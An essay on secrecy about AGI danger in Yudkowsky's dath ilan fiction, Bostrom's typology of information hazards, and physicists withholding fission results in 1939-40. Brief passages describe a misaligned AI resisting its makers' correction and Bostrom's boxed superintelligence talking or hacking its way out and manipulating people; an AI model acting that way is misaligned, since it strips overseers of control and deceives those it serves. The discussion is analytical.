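# Secrecy about the danger of AGI in dath ilan and in real disputes over information hazards

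## Dath ilan, information hazards and four kinds of secret

Dath ilan is a parallel Earth in the fiction of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on the dangers of artificial intelligence. Its people coordinate much better than we do. Some generations ago the Keepers, specialists whom everyone else trusts to handle dangerous knowledge, concluded that machines might one day out-think people and that this could kill everyone. The idea is kept secret from ordinary citizens.

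Yudkowsky is self-taught and attended neither high school nor college. In 2000 he co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that works on the risk of human extinction from AI. In 2009 he started LessWrong, a web forum on human reasoning that became the main meeting place of the "rationalist community". His non-fiction includes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 bestseller he wrote with MIRI's president, Nate Soares. He introduced dath ilan on April Fools' Day 2014, in a mock confession that he was an average man from that world and that none of his ideas were his own. LessWrong's wiki entry *Dath Ilan*, which Yudkowsky has helped to edit, describes a planet with a billion people, one world government, and technology no more advanced than Earth's.

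He later developed the setting in glowfic, a form of online fiction usually written by two or more authors taking turns. Details changed over time, and Glowfic Wiki's *Selftopias* warns that early stories may not match later ones. Only one of the stories it lists takes place even partly in dath ilan. In the others, a dath ilani arrives in a less fortunate world and has to make sense of it, so readers learn about the concealment largely from characters who didn't know what was being hidden from them.

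Dath ilan's AI policy is worth arguing about mostly because Yudkowsky invented the planet. LessWrong's *Medianworld* calls it a medianworld, a guess at what the world would be like if the average person were its author. Its handling of AI is therefore a fair guide to what Yudkowsky thinks people like himself would do if they trusted one another and had a government that worked. He has also written about how a real AGI project should run, in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (November 2017). Some of his readers treat dath ilan as a goal. Secular Solstice's *Dath Ilan*, a speech for the community's midwinter gatherings, ends with the words "Earth could be dath ilan." The speech is about electric cars in tunnels and doesn't mention the secrecy, though both depend on people's ability to act together. Unlike his Keepers, who conceal the danger, Yudkowsky has spent years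 telling the public about it. The stories are also not evidence that concealment would work, since an author can decide that the Keepers are honest and that nobody talks.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do about everything a capable human mind can do. Some writers set the bar higher. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), counts only a system at least as good as the best human specialists at every cognitive job. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers, or humanity, intend. The fear is that somebody will build AGI before anybody knows how to align it. Engineers train a modern system by adjusting billions or trillions of numbers rather than by writing out its goals, and nobody can reliably work out its goals from those numbers. A system that was smarter than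 its makers and pursued a goal they did not intend would have a reason to stop them from correcting it, and might be able to. By 2024, MIRI had concluded that human extinction is the default outcome of continuing on the current course. Many AI researchers think that conclusion is far too confident.

### Bostrom's information hazards

The usual vocabulary for dangerous knowledge comes from *Information Hazards* (2011) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. The paper defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. It sorts these hazards by how the information travels and by the harm it does, which gives more than thirty types, only some of which matter for AGI.

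A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, while an idea hazard can do harm without them. For example, the idea that a fission reaction could make a bomb may be all a well-prepared physicist needs. Bostrom adds that merely demonstrating that something is possible can make others more likely to succeed in copying it.

An attention hazard can arise even when the idea is already in print. Someone who wants to do harm must search among countless methods, and public worry helps him narrow the search. A government that talks mainly about defence against viral attack, for example, tells its enemies that viruses are promising. The better the defenders are at finding their own worst weakness, the more useful their published conclusions are to the other side. People who worry that warnings about AGI will draw others into building it have this hazard in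 mind.

Two further types involve no explicit statement. In a template hazard, people copy an example, as when a firm imitates the way a rival organises its work. In a signalling hazard, an act reveals something about the person who performs it. In Bostrom's example, able academics avoid a subject that attracts cranks because they fear looking flaky, so an important question goes without the people best equipped to answer it.

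Other knowledge harms the person who has it. It can make them a target, as happened to two doctors who refused to sign a false death certificate for Stalin's wife. The regime later executed them after a trial on supposedly unrelated charges. Knowledge can also make a person miserable, as when a dying mother learns that her son has been killed in a distant war. In rare cases, the sensation alone is harmful. In 1997, a cartoon with a flashing explosion sent 685 Japanese children to hospital.

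Online, the short form "infohazard" has come to cover both harm to the knower and harm to everybody else, and some people object to this. LessWrong's *Information Hazards* lists a July 2022 post in which Yudkowsky asked people not to use the word for information that is destructive collectively. Others have adopted "exfohazard" for knowledge that endangers people other than the one who has it. The danger of knowing how to build AGI is almost wholly collective, since it comes from what the learner may then build and not from the learning itself. In dath ilan the two kinds of harm are blurred in a way that happens to suit the Keepers. In one passage in *How dath ilan coordinates around solving AI alignment*, a collection of excerpts from the stories with commentary, a citizen wonders why the Keepers oppose teaching children more computer science, and finds it quite believable that the subject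 damages some people's minds.

Bostrom did write about AGI in the paper, and he called it an existential risk, one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He imagined a superintelligence that can communicate with its keepers only by text, but hacks or talks its way out and then persuades people to do its bidding. His scheme treats the findings that lead to such a machine as the information hazard, rather than the machine itself. As with any other dangerous technology, he calls this a "development hazard", in which findings accumulate until they amount to a capability. Bostrom names neuroscience, probability theory and semiconductor physics among the fields that may feed AI. Hardly anyone would think to classify a result in probability theory, so it is hard to know what a policy of secrecy would have to cover. Bostrom granted that thinking about existential risks might do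 more harm than good, but he published the paper in an open journal in the hope that it would not.

### Why the label does not decide the matter

Bostrom deliberately left false information out of his definition of information hazards. False information mostly does harm in obvious ways, as when someone tells patients that a carcinogenic drug is safe, and the remedy is to correct it. A true statement leaves nothing to correct, and anyone who withholds it keeps people from believing something true, so they owe those people a different kind of reason.

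Under this restriction, anyone who calls the danger of AGI an information hazard grants that the danger is real. A sceptic who thinks the warnings are baseless may also want people to stop repeating them, but his objection is that they are wrong, and he can say so in public.

Calling information hazardous also does not settle whether to withhold it. Bostrom says that his catalogue does not weigh the harms of information against its benefits, and that in many cases "the best response is no response". Ignorance has dangers too, often larger ones. When harm comes from people knowing only part of something, telling them the rest may prevent it. *Information hazard*, a wiki entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, attributes the choice to moral disagreements, such as whether knowledge is good in itself or whether restricting liberty is wrong, and factual disagreements about what suppression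 would achieve.

One factual question is how soon other people would discover the information anyway. *We summarized the top info hazard articles*, a guide on the same forum, recommends considering this early. If others are likely to have the information regardless, the guide advises controlling what people do with it, for example by outlawing the building of nuclear weapons. It suggests considering control of the information itself only when the information is rare, as it was when only the United States knew how to make the bomb.

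An information hazard may threaten only some people. From a fugitive's point of view, the chance that the police will learn his address is an information hazard, though Bostrom accepts that harming him may be right. Bostrom's list also includes an "embarrassment hazard", which covers damage to a company's reputation when the facts come out. The term therefore covers both a pathogen's genome and a company's embarrassment, so when an AI company says that a disclosure would be hazardous, it is reasonable to ask who would be harmed.

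### Possibility, danger, method and conduct

Keeping AGI secret could mean hiding any of four things. The first is possibility, the fact that people could build AGI at all. The second is danger, the fact, if it is one, that the result may be catastrophic. The third is method, or how to build AGI, including any partial finding that would help. The fourth is conduct, or what the builders have done, seen and decided.

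In practice, one of these can be secret while the others are known. After August 1945 the world knew that an atomic bomb was possible and had seen what it did to two cities, but the United States kept the method, the bomb's design, to itself. A company might instead hide the danger, advertising AGI as its goal and promising cures and growth while withholding an internal estimate that AGI could kill everyone. Conduct can be hidden too, as in Kokotajlo's essay about AGI that a company trains in secret. Outsiders might know that AGI is possible and have heard every warning, and competitors might even know the method, without knowing that the company had already built it.

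Possibility is the hardest kind of secret to keep on its own, because both a warning and a recipe reveal it. Dath ilan shows a partial way around this. In the 2014 confession, the narrator remembers a surprising amount of publicity for a branch of decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose) that dealt with agents able to modify themselves. He guesses that the authorities wanted as many people as possible to check the theory their AI developers relied on. If he is right, the public was checking part of the method without knowing its purpose.

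With that exception, dath ilan withholds all four from its citizens. Nobody publicly discusses advanced machine intelligence or the ways a civilisation might destroy itself, which hides both the possibility and the danger. Dath ilan keeps the method inside a secret project under maximum security, and researchers who join it pretend to have burned out or retired, which hides their conduct.

The case for silence depends on the kind of secret. A working recipe for AGI is dangerous in the hands of anyone with enough computers, and most people lose little by not having it. A warning does harm only if it attracts more builders than it deters, and people who never hear it cannot vote, protest or prepare. People who keep secrets about conduct are the most likely to have something of their own to protect. Silence about conduct can still have a public purpose, since an account of what a laboratory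 did may reveal how it did it.

### What to ask of any concealment

For each kind of secret, we can ask whether concealment works, what its downsides are, and who may authorise it. Bostrom says something about all three, though he leaves policy for another paper.

He is wary about whether secrecy works. A clumsy attempt to hide an idea shows an adversary that the idea is worth having, and a ban can turn a book into a bestseller, as happened when Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban Peter Wright's rather dull *Spycatcher*.

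Bostrom cites evidence of harm from both secrecy and openness. Arthur Kantrowitz, in an essay Bostrom quotes, argued that a country which is open about its technology in peacetime ends up stronger, even by the narrow measure of military power. But a study of the US Federal Reserve found that when its monetary policy committee began to publish detailed transcripts, members voiced less dissent and the quality of debate seemed to fall. Bostrom also thinks the best argument for uncompromising openness may itself rest on an information hazard, because norms of truthfulness are fragile and each convenient exception makes the next one easier.

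Kantrowitz observed that people inside a culture of secrecy get status from it, which makes them poor judges of how much secrecy is needed. Bostrom similarly argues that scholars will favour their own field, so outsiders should take part if society is to decide which knowledge to promote and which to impede.

Yudkowsky's critics have made the same criticism of him. Liron Shapira interviewed Holly Elmore, the head of the campaign group PauseAI US, in *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, a 2026 episode of his podcast. Elmore accused Yudkowsky of having once planned to have his own team at MIRI build an AI and use it, without asking humanity first, for a "pivotal act", a single drastic step that would settle humanity's situation. Shapira replied that Yudkowsky would probably have involved more people as he got further along, and Elmore asked at what point he would have done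 so.

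## How dath ilan hides AGI from its own citizens

The narrator of the 2014 confession works out for himself that his home planet, dath ilan, was hiding something, after he finds himself on Earth with a new set of memories. They include the dangers of nanotechnology, superviruses and advanced machine intelligence, which nobody in dath ilan talked about. He is sure that its leaders had enough imagination to think of these dangers, so he concludes that they had decided public discussion would not help. He also remembers that computing stalled about ten years before he left, and he now believes dath ilan could have built faster chips if its leaders had thought it wise.

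On a later April Fools' Day, Yudkowsky again presented the secret as a character's guess. He was answering questions about "parallel Earth" on Facebook when a reader asked what that world's biggest problem was. He replied, still in character, that he would assume its "Senior Very Serious People" were worried about AGI. One new reason he gave was that his schooling there had equipped him to reason correctly about AGI as soon as somebody mentioned it, although the lessons were officially about hypothetical aliens and badly run economies.

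He named two ideas that the lessons had conveyed. Orthogonality is the thesis that a mind can be extremely intelligent and still pursue almost any goal, so nobody should expect a smarter being to be kinder. Under Goodhart's Curse, a powerful agent that pursues an imperfect measure of what you want tends to end up in the very cases where the measure doesn't match what you want. A teacher could illustrate orthogonality with visiting aliens, and Goodhart's Curse with a factory whose owner pays by the nail and gets millions of nails too small to use. A pupil who understands both ideas knows most of the argument that AGI is dangerous, and lacks only the information that somebody might build such an agent.

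The collaborative stories made the guess a fact about dath ilan. Several of them follow Thellim, a dath ilani matchmaker who ends up in other worlds. Glowfic Wiki credits one, *but hurting people is wrong*, to Alicorn and Iarwain (Yudkowsky's pen name). The Thellim material includes the meeting where dath ilan's government adopted the policy. Glowfic also added the screening of history, dath ilan's deliberate removal of its past from public knowledge. According to Glowfic Wiki, the posts about dath ilan outside glowfic do not include it.

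Project Lawful, also known as planecrash, came later. TV Tropes describes it as mainly the work of Yudkowsky and a writer who goes by Lintamande. In *ProjectLawful.com*, a LessWrong discussion, a reader explains that the story's magical world is Lintamande's version of the setting of the role-playing game Pathfinder. Keltham, a young man from dath ilan, arrives there and discovers that gods exist. He begins to wonder why he never heard anyone at home speculate about superhuman agents, even though the subject is interesting and many people could have thought of it. He also wonders whether dath ilan once had gods, and whether its government hid the past so that nobody would learn how to pray to them.

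### A vote without the reasons

The decision came a few generations before Thellim's time. The highest of the Keepers called the Nine Legislators, who sit at the top of dath ilan's government, to a secret meeting. Soon after, she and the Nine summoned the 324 Representatives to an emergency closed assembly.

With the Nine standing beside her, she told the Representatives that the universe had turned out to be harsher and more dangerous than anyone had hoped, and that Civilization, as dath ilan calls its society, had to shift much of its effort from thriving to surviving. She asked them to slow some major technologies and halt others. Enforcing this would take far more electronic surveillance than anyone had ever considered allowing. She also said that about a fifth of the world's smart people, present and future, should appear to burn out or retire and then work in private on a new secret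 project.

She did not tell the Representatives why. They could in principle hear the reasoning, but telling them then would add a noticeable risk, because nobody had yet built the system to stop information from spreading. Waiting was sensible, since a secret is most exposed when its holders first share it, and 324 people are a lot to tell. But it also meant that the assembly had to approve the system before anyone outside a very small group could check whether dath ilan needed it.

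The highest Keeper gave up her life to show that she meant it, and with it the chance of future revival that almost everyone in dath ilan has. Yudkowsky then explains why the Representatives should have ignored this. Giving way would reward the act and put later leaders under pressure to do the same, until only people willing to die became leaders. Any sensible assembly would therefore ignore it, and a sensible leader who foresaw that would not try it.

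Yet the Representatives did take her proposal more seriously, and they adopted it. This baffled one LessWrong reader, since it seems to break a principle dath ilani learn as children, which is to choose a response by considering how people will behave if they expect it. Another reader suggested that the Representatives believed no sane person would do what she had done, but believed even more firmly that Keepers are sane. The easiest way to keep both beliefs was to conclude that things were far worse than they had supposed. On this reading, the rule against rewarding such a sacrifice was suited to the world as the Representatives had understood it, and her death persuaded them that they had misunderstood it.

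Even so, her death showed only that she was sincere. People have died for mistaken beliefs, and the assembly had no way to examine hers. This leaves open whether a vote on those terms is valid consent.

### What the plan changed

Dath ilan already restricts some dangerous technologies openly. In *aviation is the most dangerous routine activity*, a glowfic story set on a dath ilani airliner, almost everybody wants a guarantee that no uninsured aircraft will fall on their house, so the whole population jointly rents the rights to the planet's airspace. Every aircraft flies on a schedule and carries a tamper-proof transponder that reports its position to satellites. A few people call this inescapable tyranny, but others dismiss the complaint and point out that nuclear reactors and biotechnology laboratories are regulated uniformly too.

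Unlike those rules, the limits on computing don't come with reasons that anyone can check. If the government explained why it wanted slower chips, it would reveal that thinking machines are possible. So it has to hold the technology back while people believe that progress is naturally slow, or that the Keepers have some unrelated worry.

The secret project is hard to hide because it is so large. Yudkowsky doesn't say how smart a person must be to count towards the fifth. If the pool is the smartest one per cent of a billion people, a fifth of it is two million, all with relatives and former colleagues. Citizens would see talented people burn out at a strikingly high rate. After a few generations, though, nobody alive would remember a lower rate, and the screening of history would have removed the old figures.

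Philosophers and lawyers call a secret deep when the public does not suspect that it exists, and shallow when people know that something is being withheld but not what. AGI is meant to be a deep secret in dath ilan. The screening of history is a shallow one, because everybody knows that the government hid the past at great expense, but only people in on the secret know why. Knowing that the past was hidden encourages people to guess the reason, which is a problem if the right guess reveals the secret of AGI.

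Schooling makes people less likely to guess what is being hidden, or at least more polite about it when they do. In *the meeting of their minds*, a later part of Project Lawful, Keltham recalls that teachers in dath ilan lead children to discover the equations of gravity for themselves, and don't tell them the equations are only an approximation until the children begin to suspect it. Children taught this way get used to the idea that adults hold things back for kind reasons, but they also get a lot of practice at working out what the adults have left unsaid.

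Carissa Sevar, a wizard from the other world, is suspicious of this education. She is learning dath ilan's mental techniques from Keltham by reading his mind, and she thinks people designed them to produce dath ilani, by settling a person's inner conflicts the way dath ilan would. She doesn't accuse anyone of bad faith, and she grants that every society raises children in its own values. Keltham replies that his world goes to unusual lengths to let people become themselves, and teaches that you don't really have knowledge until you could reinvent it from scratch. The argument bears on the secrecy about AGI, though neither of them is discussing it here. If the people who keep the secret also shape how everyone reasons, citizens' contentment with the arrangement is weak evidence that it is a good one.

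### The Keepers' bids

Dath ilan makes many decisions using prediction markets, in which people bet on what will happen and the price of a bet serves as an estimate of the outcome's probability. Before adopting a policy, citizens can check the market's estimates of its likely effects. Keepers may trade in at least some of these markets, which gives them a way to stop things without explaining why.

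The Keepers bid against teaching more computer science in schools. The only bad consequence they specified was that "people will later vote that was a bad idea". A citizen puzzled by this in Project Lawful admits that whatever the Keepers bid against mostly doesn't get done, and that corrupt Keepers could steer Civilization this way. He adds that this bid doesn't fit any obvious plan for world domination.

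That last remark points to a real but modest check on the Keepers. Their bids are visible, so citizens can at least ask who gains from them. The highest Keeper also had to persuade an assembly instead of simply issuing orders. But outsiders can't tell whether a bid prevents a catastrophe or only an embarrassment. The citizen even thinks it would be unhelpful to compile a public list of the Keepers' inscrutable bids, which rules out the most obvious way to look for a pattern.

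The Keepers' remit also extends well beyond preventing extinction. In Project Lawful, people who have broken down mentally under extreme strain are supposed to recover with a Keeper's help. According to Glowfic Wiki, dath ilan treats the concept of sadomasochism as an information hazard, because so many more people there would want to inflict pain than to receive it. In the early stories, people had merely never heard of it. Hiding a source of sexual frustration is very different from preventing extinction, and a body that may do both on its own authority will find it hard to define the limits of that authority.

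Readers have noticed that Keepers' bids can give away that a secret exists, because trading on secret information moves the price and everybody else can see the change. A Keeper could try to bid as she would if she did not know the secret, but then the price would not reflect her real judgement. The reply on LessWrong is that leaking a little is the lesser evil, because Keepers hide AGI in order to prevent it. If computing starts to advance too quickly, they have failed, however well they have kept the secret. Their reputation lets them tell people to leave something alone and not to ask too hard why. That works for any single bid, but over many years, bids against computer lessons and faster chips would begin to form a pattern.

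### The 97% forecast

People in dath ilan practice cryonics, which means preserving the dead at very low temperatures in the hope that a later age can revive them. Only about a hundred people a year die without being preserved. Prediction markets in which Keepers may trade put the chance of eventual revival at 97%.

The character who reports this number finds it outrageous. It covers everything that has to go right: revival must be physically possible, somebody must develop the technology, Civilization must last that long, and the preserved must stay safe in the meantime. Someone well calibrated at 97% would expect to be wrong about once in thirty unrelated forecasts made with that confidence. The character supposes that the Keepers know of something they could do for the preserved that nobody else knows about.

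The LessWrong user who collected these passages argued that a 97% chance of revival means at least a 97% chance of solving alignment, because an unaligned AGI would kill everyone, including the preserved. He reported that Yudkowsky had confirmed this reading in a private message. The confirmation is evidence of what Yudkowsky intends for dath ilan, but other readers objected that the 97% figure does not imply the user's conclusion.

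Their main objection is that dath ilan might never build AGI at all. It could hold the technology back for centuries and revive people by other means. The arithmetic is easy to set out. Let A stand for solving alignment and R for revival:

P(R) = P(A) × P(R given A) + P(not A) × P(R given not A)

If revival is impossible without aligned AGI, the last term is zero, and P(A) must be at least 97%. Suppose, for illustration, that revival is certain with aligned AGI and 95% likely without it. Then P(A) need only be 40%, since 0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.97. If revival were 97% likely even without aligned AGI, the forecast would imply no lower limit on P(A). So the inference depends on whether a civilisation could repair a frozen brain without very powerful AI. One sceptic doubted that anyone could be so confident of revival without counting on strong AI. A defender thought revival was an engineering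 problem that dath ilan probably planned to hand to its AGI.

The number is also odd as a market price, because most traders have never heard of the greatest danger to the outcome they are betting on. One reader wrote that if the Keepers have enough money to outbid everyone else, the result is "a press statement from the keepers". Defenders suggested that ordinary people would decline to trade against those who know more, or that the Keepers run their own internal market. Either would make the price informative, but only about the Keepers' opinion, which citizens would have to take on trust.

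People also argued over whether anybody could be 97% sure of something so remote. A thousand independent threats, each with a 0.003% chance of ruining everything, add up to a risk of about 3%. A defender answered with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of natural extinction risks, which are roughly one in a thousand per millennium for supervolcanoes and one in a hundred thousand for asteroids and comets. Those risks barely lower the forecast. However, they don't cover political upheaval or the possibility that the method of preservation never worked. To believe the method worked, the reader has to accept Yudkowsky's premise that dath ilan's neuroscience is very good.

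### Would anyone notice?

The airliner story shows both openness and accepted secrecy in dath ilan. When the plane loses every radio link at once, the captain tells the passengers exactly which frequencies have failed, what the crew has ruled out and what she will do next. A steward is ready to run an emergency prediction market on board, where anyone with a critical insight can stake a small sum for a large reward. The same people also accept that big cities and nuclear plants probably have missiles to shoot down stray aircraft, and that nobody will confirm it.

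Some readers doubt that such a society could also contain a conspiracy to slow down computing. One argued that in a free market, the company with the fastest computers drives the others out of business unless everybody agrees not to build better ones, and such an agreement would be conspicuous. Making people cleverer may not help, since clever people in competing firms compete harder. A defender replied that intellectuals in dath ilan understand why some subjects should stay out of public discussion, and that even on Earth most people have never heard of some world-changing ideas, such as iterated embryo selection, a proposal for breeding over many generations in the laboratory. But anyone on Earth who is curious about embryo selection can look it up, while the Keepers have to make sure that a curious person finds nothing about AGI, and the lack of information can itself be a clue.

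Some invented figures show how strong a clue silence might be. Suppose a citizen starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that somebody is suppressing all talk of thinking machines. Suppose also that suppression produces total silence 90% of the time, and that an educated planet without it would stay silent only 2% of the time. Out of 10,000 such planets, 100 would have suppression, and 90 of those would be silent. Of the other 9,900, 198 would be silent too. Suppression is therefore present on 90 of the 288 silent planets, so the silence alone raises the citizen's estimate from 1% to about 31%.

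The result depends heavily on the 2%. If a planet without a conspiracy would stay silent 20% of the time, because the idea is less obvious than it looks to us, the citizen's probability of a conspiracy would be only about 4%. A second, independent clue that is three times as likely with a conspiracy as without one, such as the stalled chips, would raise the 31% to about 58%.

A defender of the Keepers can reasonably answer that the citizen can't start the calculation until he has thought of thinking machines. People do not notice the absence of a subject they have never imagined. Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist, could infer a secret bomb programme from missing papers on nuclear fission because he already knew what fission was. The narrator of the confession calls the silence conspicuous only "in retrospect", from Earth, and Keltham starts to wonder only after he has met gods. Conspiracies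 are also a familiar joke in dath ilan, so someone who guessed the truth might dismiss it as a cliché. When the plane loses contact, a steward suggests that the criminals hiding in Civilization's shadows have finally made their move, and Thellim, a passenger, jokes that characters in stories always begin by ruling out a giant criminal conspiracy.

The Keepers could also avoid total silence. If they let a few dull or cranky speculations about thinking machines circulate, a suspicious citizen would find roughly what he would expect on a planet with nothing to hide. But people would then have heard of the idea, and some would take it seriously. The lessons about aliens carry a milder form of the same risk, because they prepare recruits for the secret project but also make it easier for an outsider to reach the idea on his own.

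### Brennan's "dark ilan"

Fans have written stories about this secrecy, and their inventions are easy to confuse with Yudkowsky's. *dark ilan*, by the blogger Ozy Brennan, follows Vellam, a cheese inspector of ordinary intelligence who worked out the secret of AGI for himself. He kept quiet for two years, then reported it and went to live in the hidden AI laboratory, which Brennan calls the Basement of the World. One in ten of the people there also worked out the secret for themselves. In this version, the Keepers deal with people who guess the secret by bringing them into it.

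Vellam then notices that screening history makes no sense as a way of hiding AGI. His world has machine learning for self-driving cars and algorithms that trade in prediction markets, which are much better hints that a thinking machine is possible than whether fire came before agriculture. A Keeper tells him that the real danger is people learning how quickly computers are supposed to improve. He answers that the government would then need to hide only the century or two before the computer, and that the faster computers developed, the less history there would be to hide. When she mentions engineered pandemics and nanotechnology, he asks whether those appeared at the same time as writing, since otherwise they wouldn't explain hiding history that far back.

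Brennan's Keepers take an oath never to lie, though they may mislead people with true statements. Vellam goes back over the conversation and realises that the Keeper questioned his evidence and assumptions without saying that he was wrong. He takes this as confirmation. The oath makes Keepers trustworthy, but it also lets a careful listener learn from what they avoid saying.

The explanation he eventually gets is a joke. In it, the universe is full of unaligned superintelligences, people in the past made bargains with them, and the government hid all of history because it couldn't think of another way to hide the evidence. Cats are also intelligent and would prefer that humans didn't know. None of this comes from Yudkowsky, and some of it contradicts other stories. For example, nobody in Brennan's dath ilan goes to the Moon, but some people do in the airliner story.

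Vellam's objection, however, applies to Yudkowsky's version as well. One possible reply, which Brennan's Keeper does not make, is that if the government had hidden only the last two centuries, the cut-off date would show everybody when the dangerous thing began. A clever citizen could then work forward from the last visible year. Hiding all of history gives no such starting point. But it is a drastic way to hide a date, and it leaves everyone with a large and obvious mystery. It also deprives people of any record of how earlier governments used secrecy, which they would need to judge the present one.

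### Fiction as evidence

One commenter pointed to Yudkowsky's own warning against generalising from fictional evidence. Yudkowsky gave dath ilan honest Keepers and a population that is on average as intelligent as he is. Another reader was reminded of a joke about Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, in which Heinlein announces a plan for the perfect revolution whose first two steps are to live on the Moon and to discover an omnipresent sentient computer.

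Yudkowsky's Facebook answers left some people dissatisfied for the same reason. When they asked how dath ilan solved some problem, he often replied that its people were good at coordinating, so the problem did not come up, but he didn't explain how they had achieved this.

A thought experiment can still show what a plan requires and whether its parts fit together. Vellam's objection is a good one even though Vellam is fictional, and so is the complaint that a well-informed bid reveals information. An author's choices can also be informative when they go against his interests. Yudkowsky could have made the secret as easy to keep as he liked. He gave dath ilan a single government and citizens who mostly follow the Keepers' advice, and he still thought it would need more surveillance than its people had ever considered allowing.

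## Scientists who withheld dangerous results, 1939 to 2024

In 1939 a few physicists tried to keep a discovery from Nazi Germany, with no government behind them and no way to punish anyone who refused to join. Their leader, the Hungarian refugee Leo Szilard, had been thinking since 1933 about a nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron (one of the particles in an atomic nucleus) strikes a nucleus and releases more than one new neutron, and these strike further nuclei. He saw that this might make possible a bomb thousands of times more powerful than any existing one. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes Szilard's first plan, from 1935, to show dangerous results only to nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the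 time.

Szilard had also patented the idea in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. A patent normally makes an invention public, so in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* Katja Grace asked Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, how this one was supposed to help. Grace was studying Szilard for MIRI, which wanted to know whether his efforts held lessons for AI. The patent neither hid the idea nor brought it to the military's notice, and according to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises her study, it is unclear which of the two he intended.

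In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, heard about fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus by a neutron. If fission also released neutrons, a chain reaction might be possible. He urged secrecy on Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought caution meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that a chain reaction would happen.

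On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, France's foremost nuclear physicist. In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled proposing that physicists in England, France and America discuss the subject privately, and publish nothing if fission did release neutrons. The letter itself was more tentative. According to Weart, Szilard mainly wanted to explain a cable that might follow, and no cable came for weeks. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days after Szilard, without mentioning secrecy. In March Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

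The Columbia physicists had found the same thing, and Fermi had reluctantly agreed to hold their papers back. One important number, the average number of neutrons released per fission, was still secret. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, another refugee, cabled Paris with a fuller scheme. Authors would still send papers to journals, so that they kept credit for their discoveries, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Prominent British physicists and a rival group in Washington agreed, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

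Joliot refused, calling the proposal reasonable but too late because the American press had already reported that the Washington group had seen neutrons. Szilard cabled back that those neutrons were a harmless side effect of fission, but Joliot still published. His colleagues later gave Weart and others further reasons. Joliot believed in open science, and the team needed results to win money for research on nuclear power. They doubted that everyone would honour a pact that only two refugees seemed to be promoting, and they expected copies of the papers to reach Germany anyway.

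On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real prospect. German scientists sent two separate letters about it to their authorities, and in Britain George Thomson warned his government. Both countries then began official research.

### The unilateralist's curse

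Joliot's decision illustrates a problem described in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). Suppose several people care only about the common good, and each can alone take a step that affects everybody. Each estimates how much good the step would do, and some estimates are too high. The most optimistic person then decides for everybody, even if all the others have judged correctly.

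The formula is short. Suppose that publishing a result would be a mistake, and that each of N groups has an independent probability p of wrongly deciding to publish. One group stays silent with probability 1 − p, and all of them stay silent with probability (1 − p)^N, so:

P(someone publishes) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each of N = 20 groups independently has a probability p = 0.1 of wrongly deciding to publish, the chance that all twenty stay silent is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 88%.

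This depends on the groups making their mistakes independently. If all twenty relied on the same calculation, they would all be right or wrong together, and the chance of publication would be only 10%. The groups could also lower the chance by conferring and agreeing to publish only on a majority vote. At least eleven would then have to be wrong, which under the original assumptions has a probability of less than one in a million. But to confer, the groups have to know who the others are, and they may have to show one another what they want to hide.

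Groups that can't confer can still raise their standards for acting. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each group should ask how good a step would be if everyone else had judged it less favourably. In one example, the value of a step and the error in judging it each have a standard deviation of 1. With two groups, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

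The physicists did confer in 1939, but that didn't prevent publication. Fermi had said he would abide by a majority at Columbia, but Joliot had never agreed to let a majority decide for him. The case also doesn't fit the model perfectly. Weart found that only Paris and Columbia were doing the crucial experiment, and two groups with p = 0.1 give a risk of just 19%. Joliot's team, however, believed that scientists everywhere were working on it. A group that expects somebody else to publish has little reason to stay silent, even if it thinks publication is harmful. Joliot also stood to lose credit and funding by staying silent, whereas the people in the model want nothing for themselves.

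Bostrom and colleagues' example from 1939 is a different physicist, Joseph Rotblat. He also realised that fission could lead to a bomb, and at first told nobody. When war broke out he confided in people he worked with, which Bostrom and colleagues say triggered Britain's bomb project. But Weart traces official British research to Thomson's alarm, some months earlier, at the French paper.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, emphasizes that Bostrom and colleagues don't claim clear historical support for their remedy. Joliot's case doesn't clearly support it either, since his paper alerted British scientists as well as German ones. Whether publishing it was a mistake depends partly on whether the Allies would have started in time without it.

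### Graphite and the missing papers

The war made secrecy easier to accept, though American journals kept publishing papers about fission well into 1940. In February 1940 Szilard withheld his own calculations for a nuclear reactor, and in April he persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back his doctoral thesis. Szilard saw that withholding results harmed unknown physicists more than famous ones, and suggested a fund to compensate them. The government's uranium committee left decisions about secrecy to the physicists.

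Anderson and Fermi had meanwhile measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, was the convenient choice, and the measurement was encouraging. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish it. But George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, decided Szilard was right, and Fermi kept the result secret.

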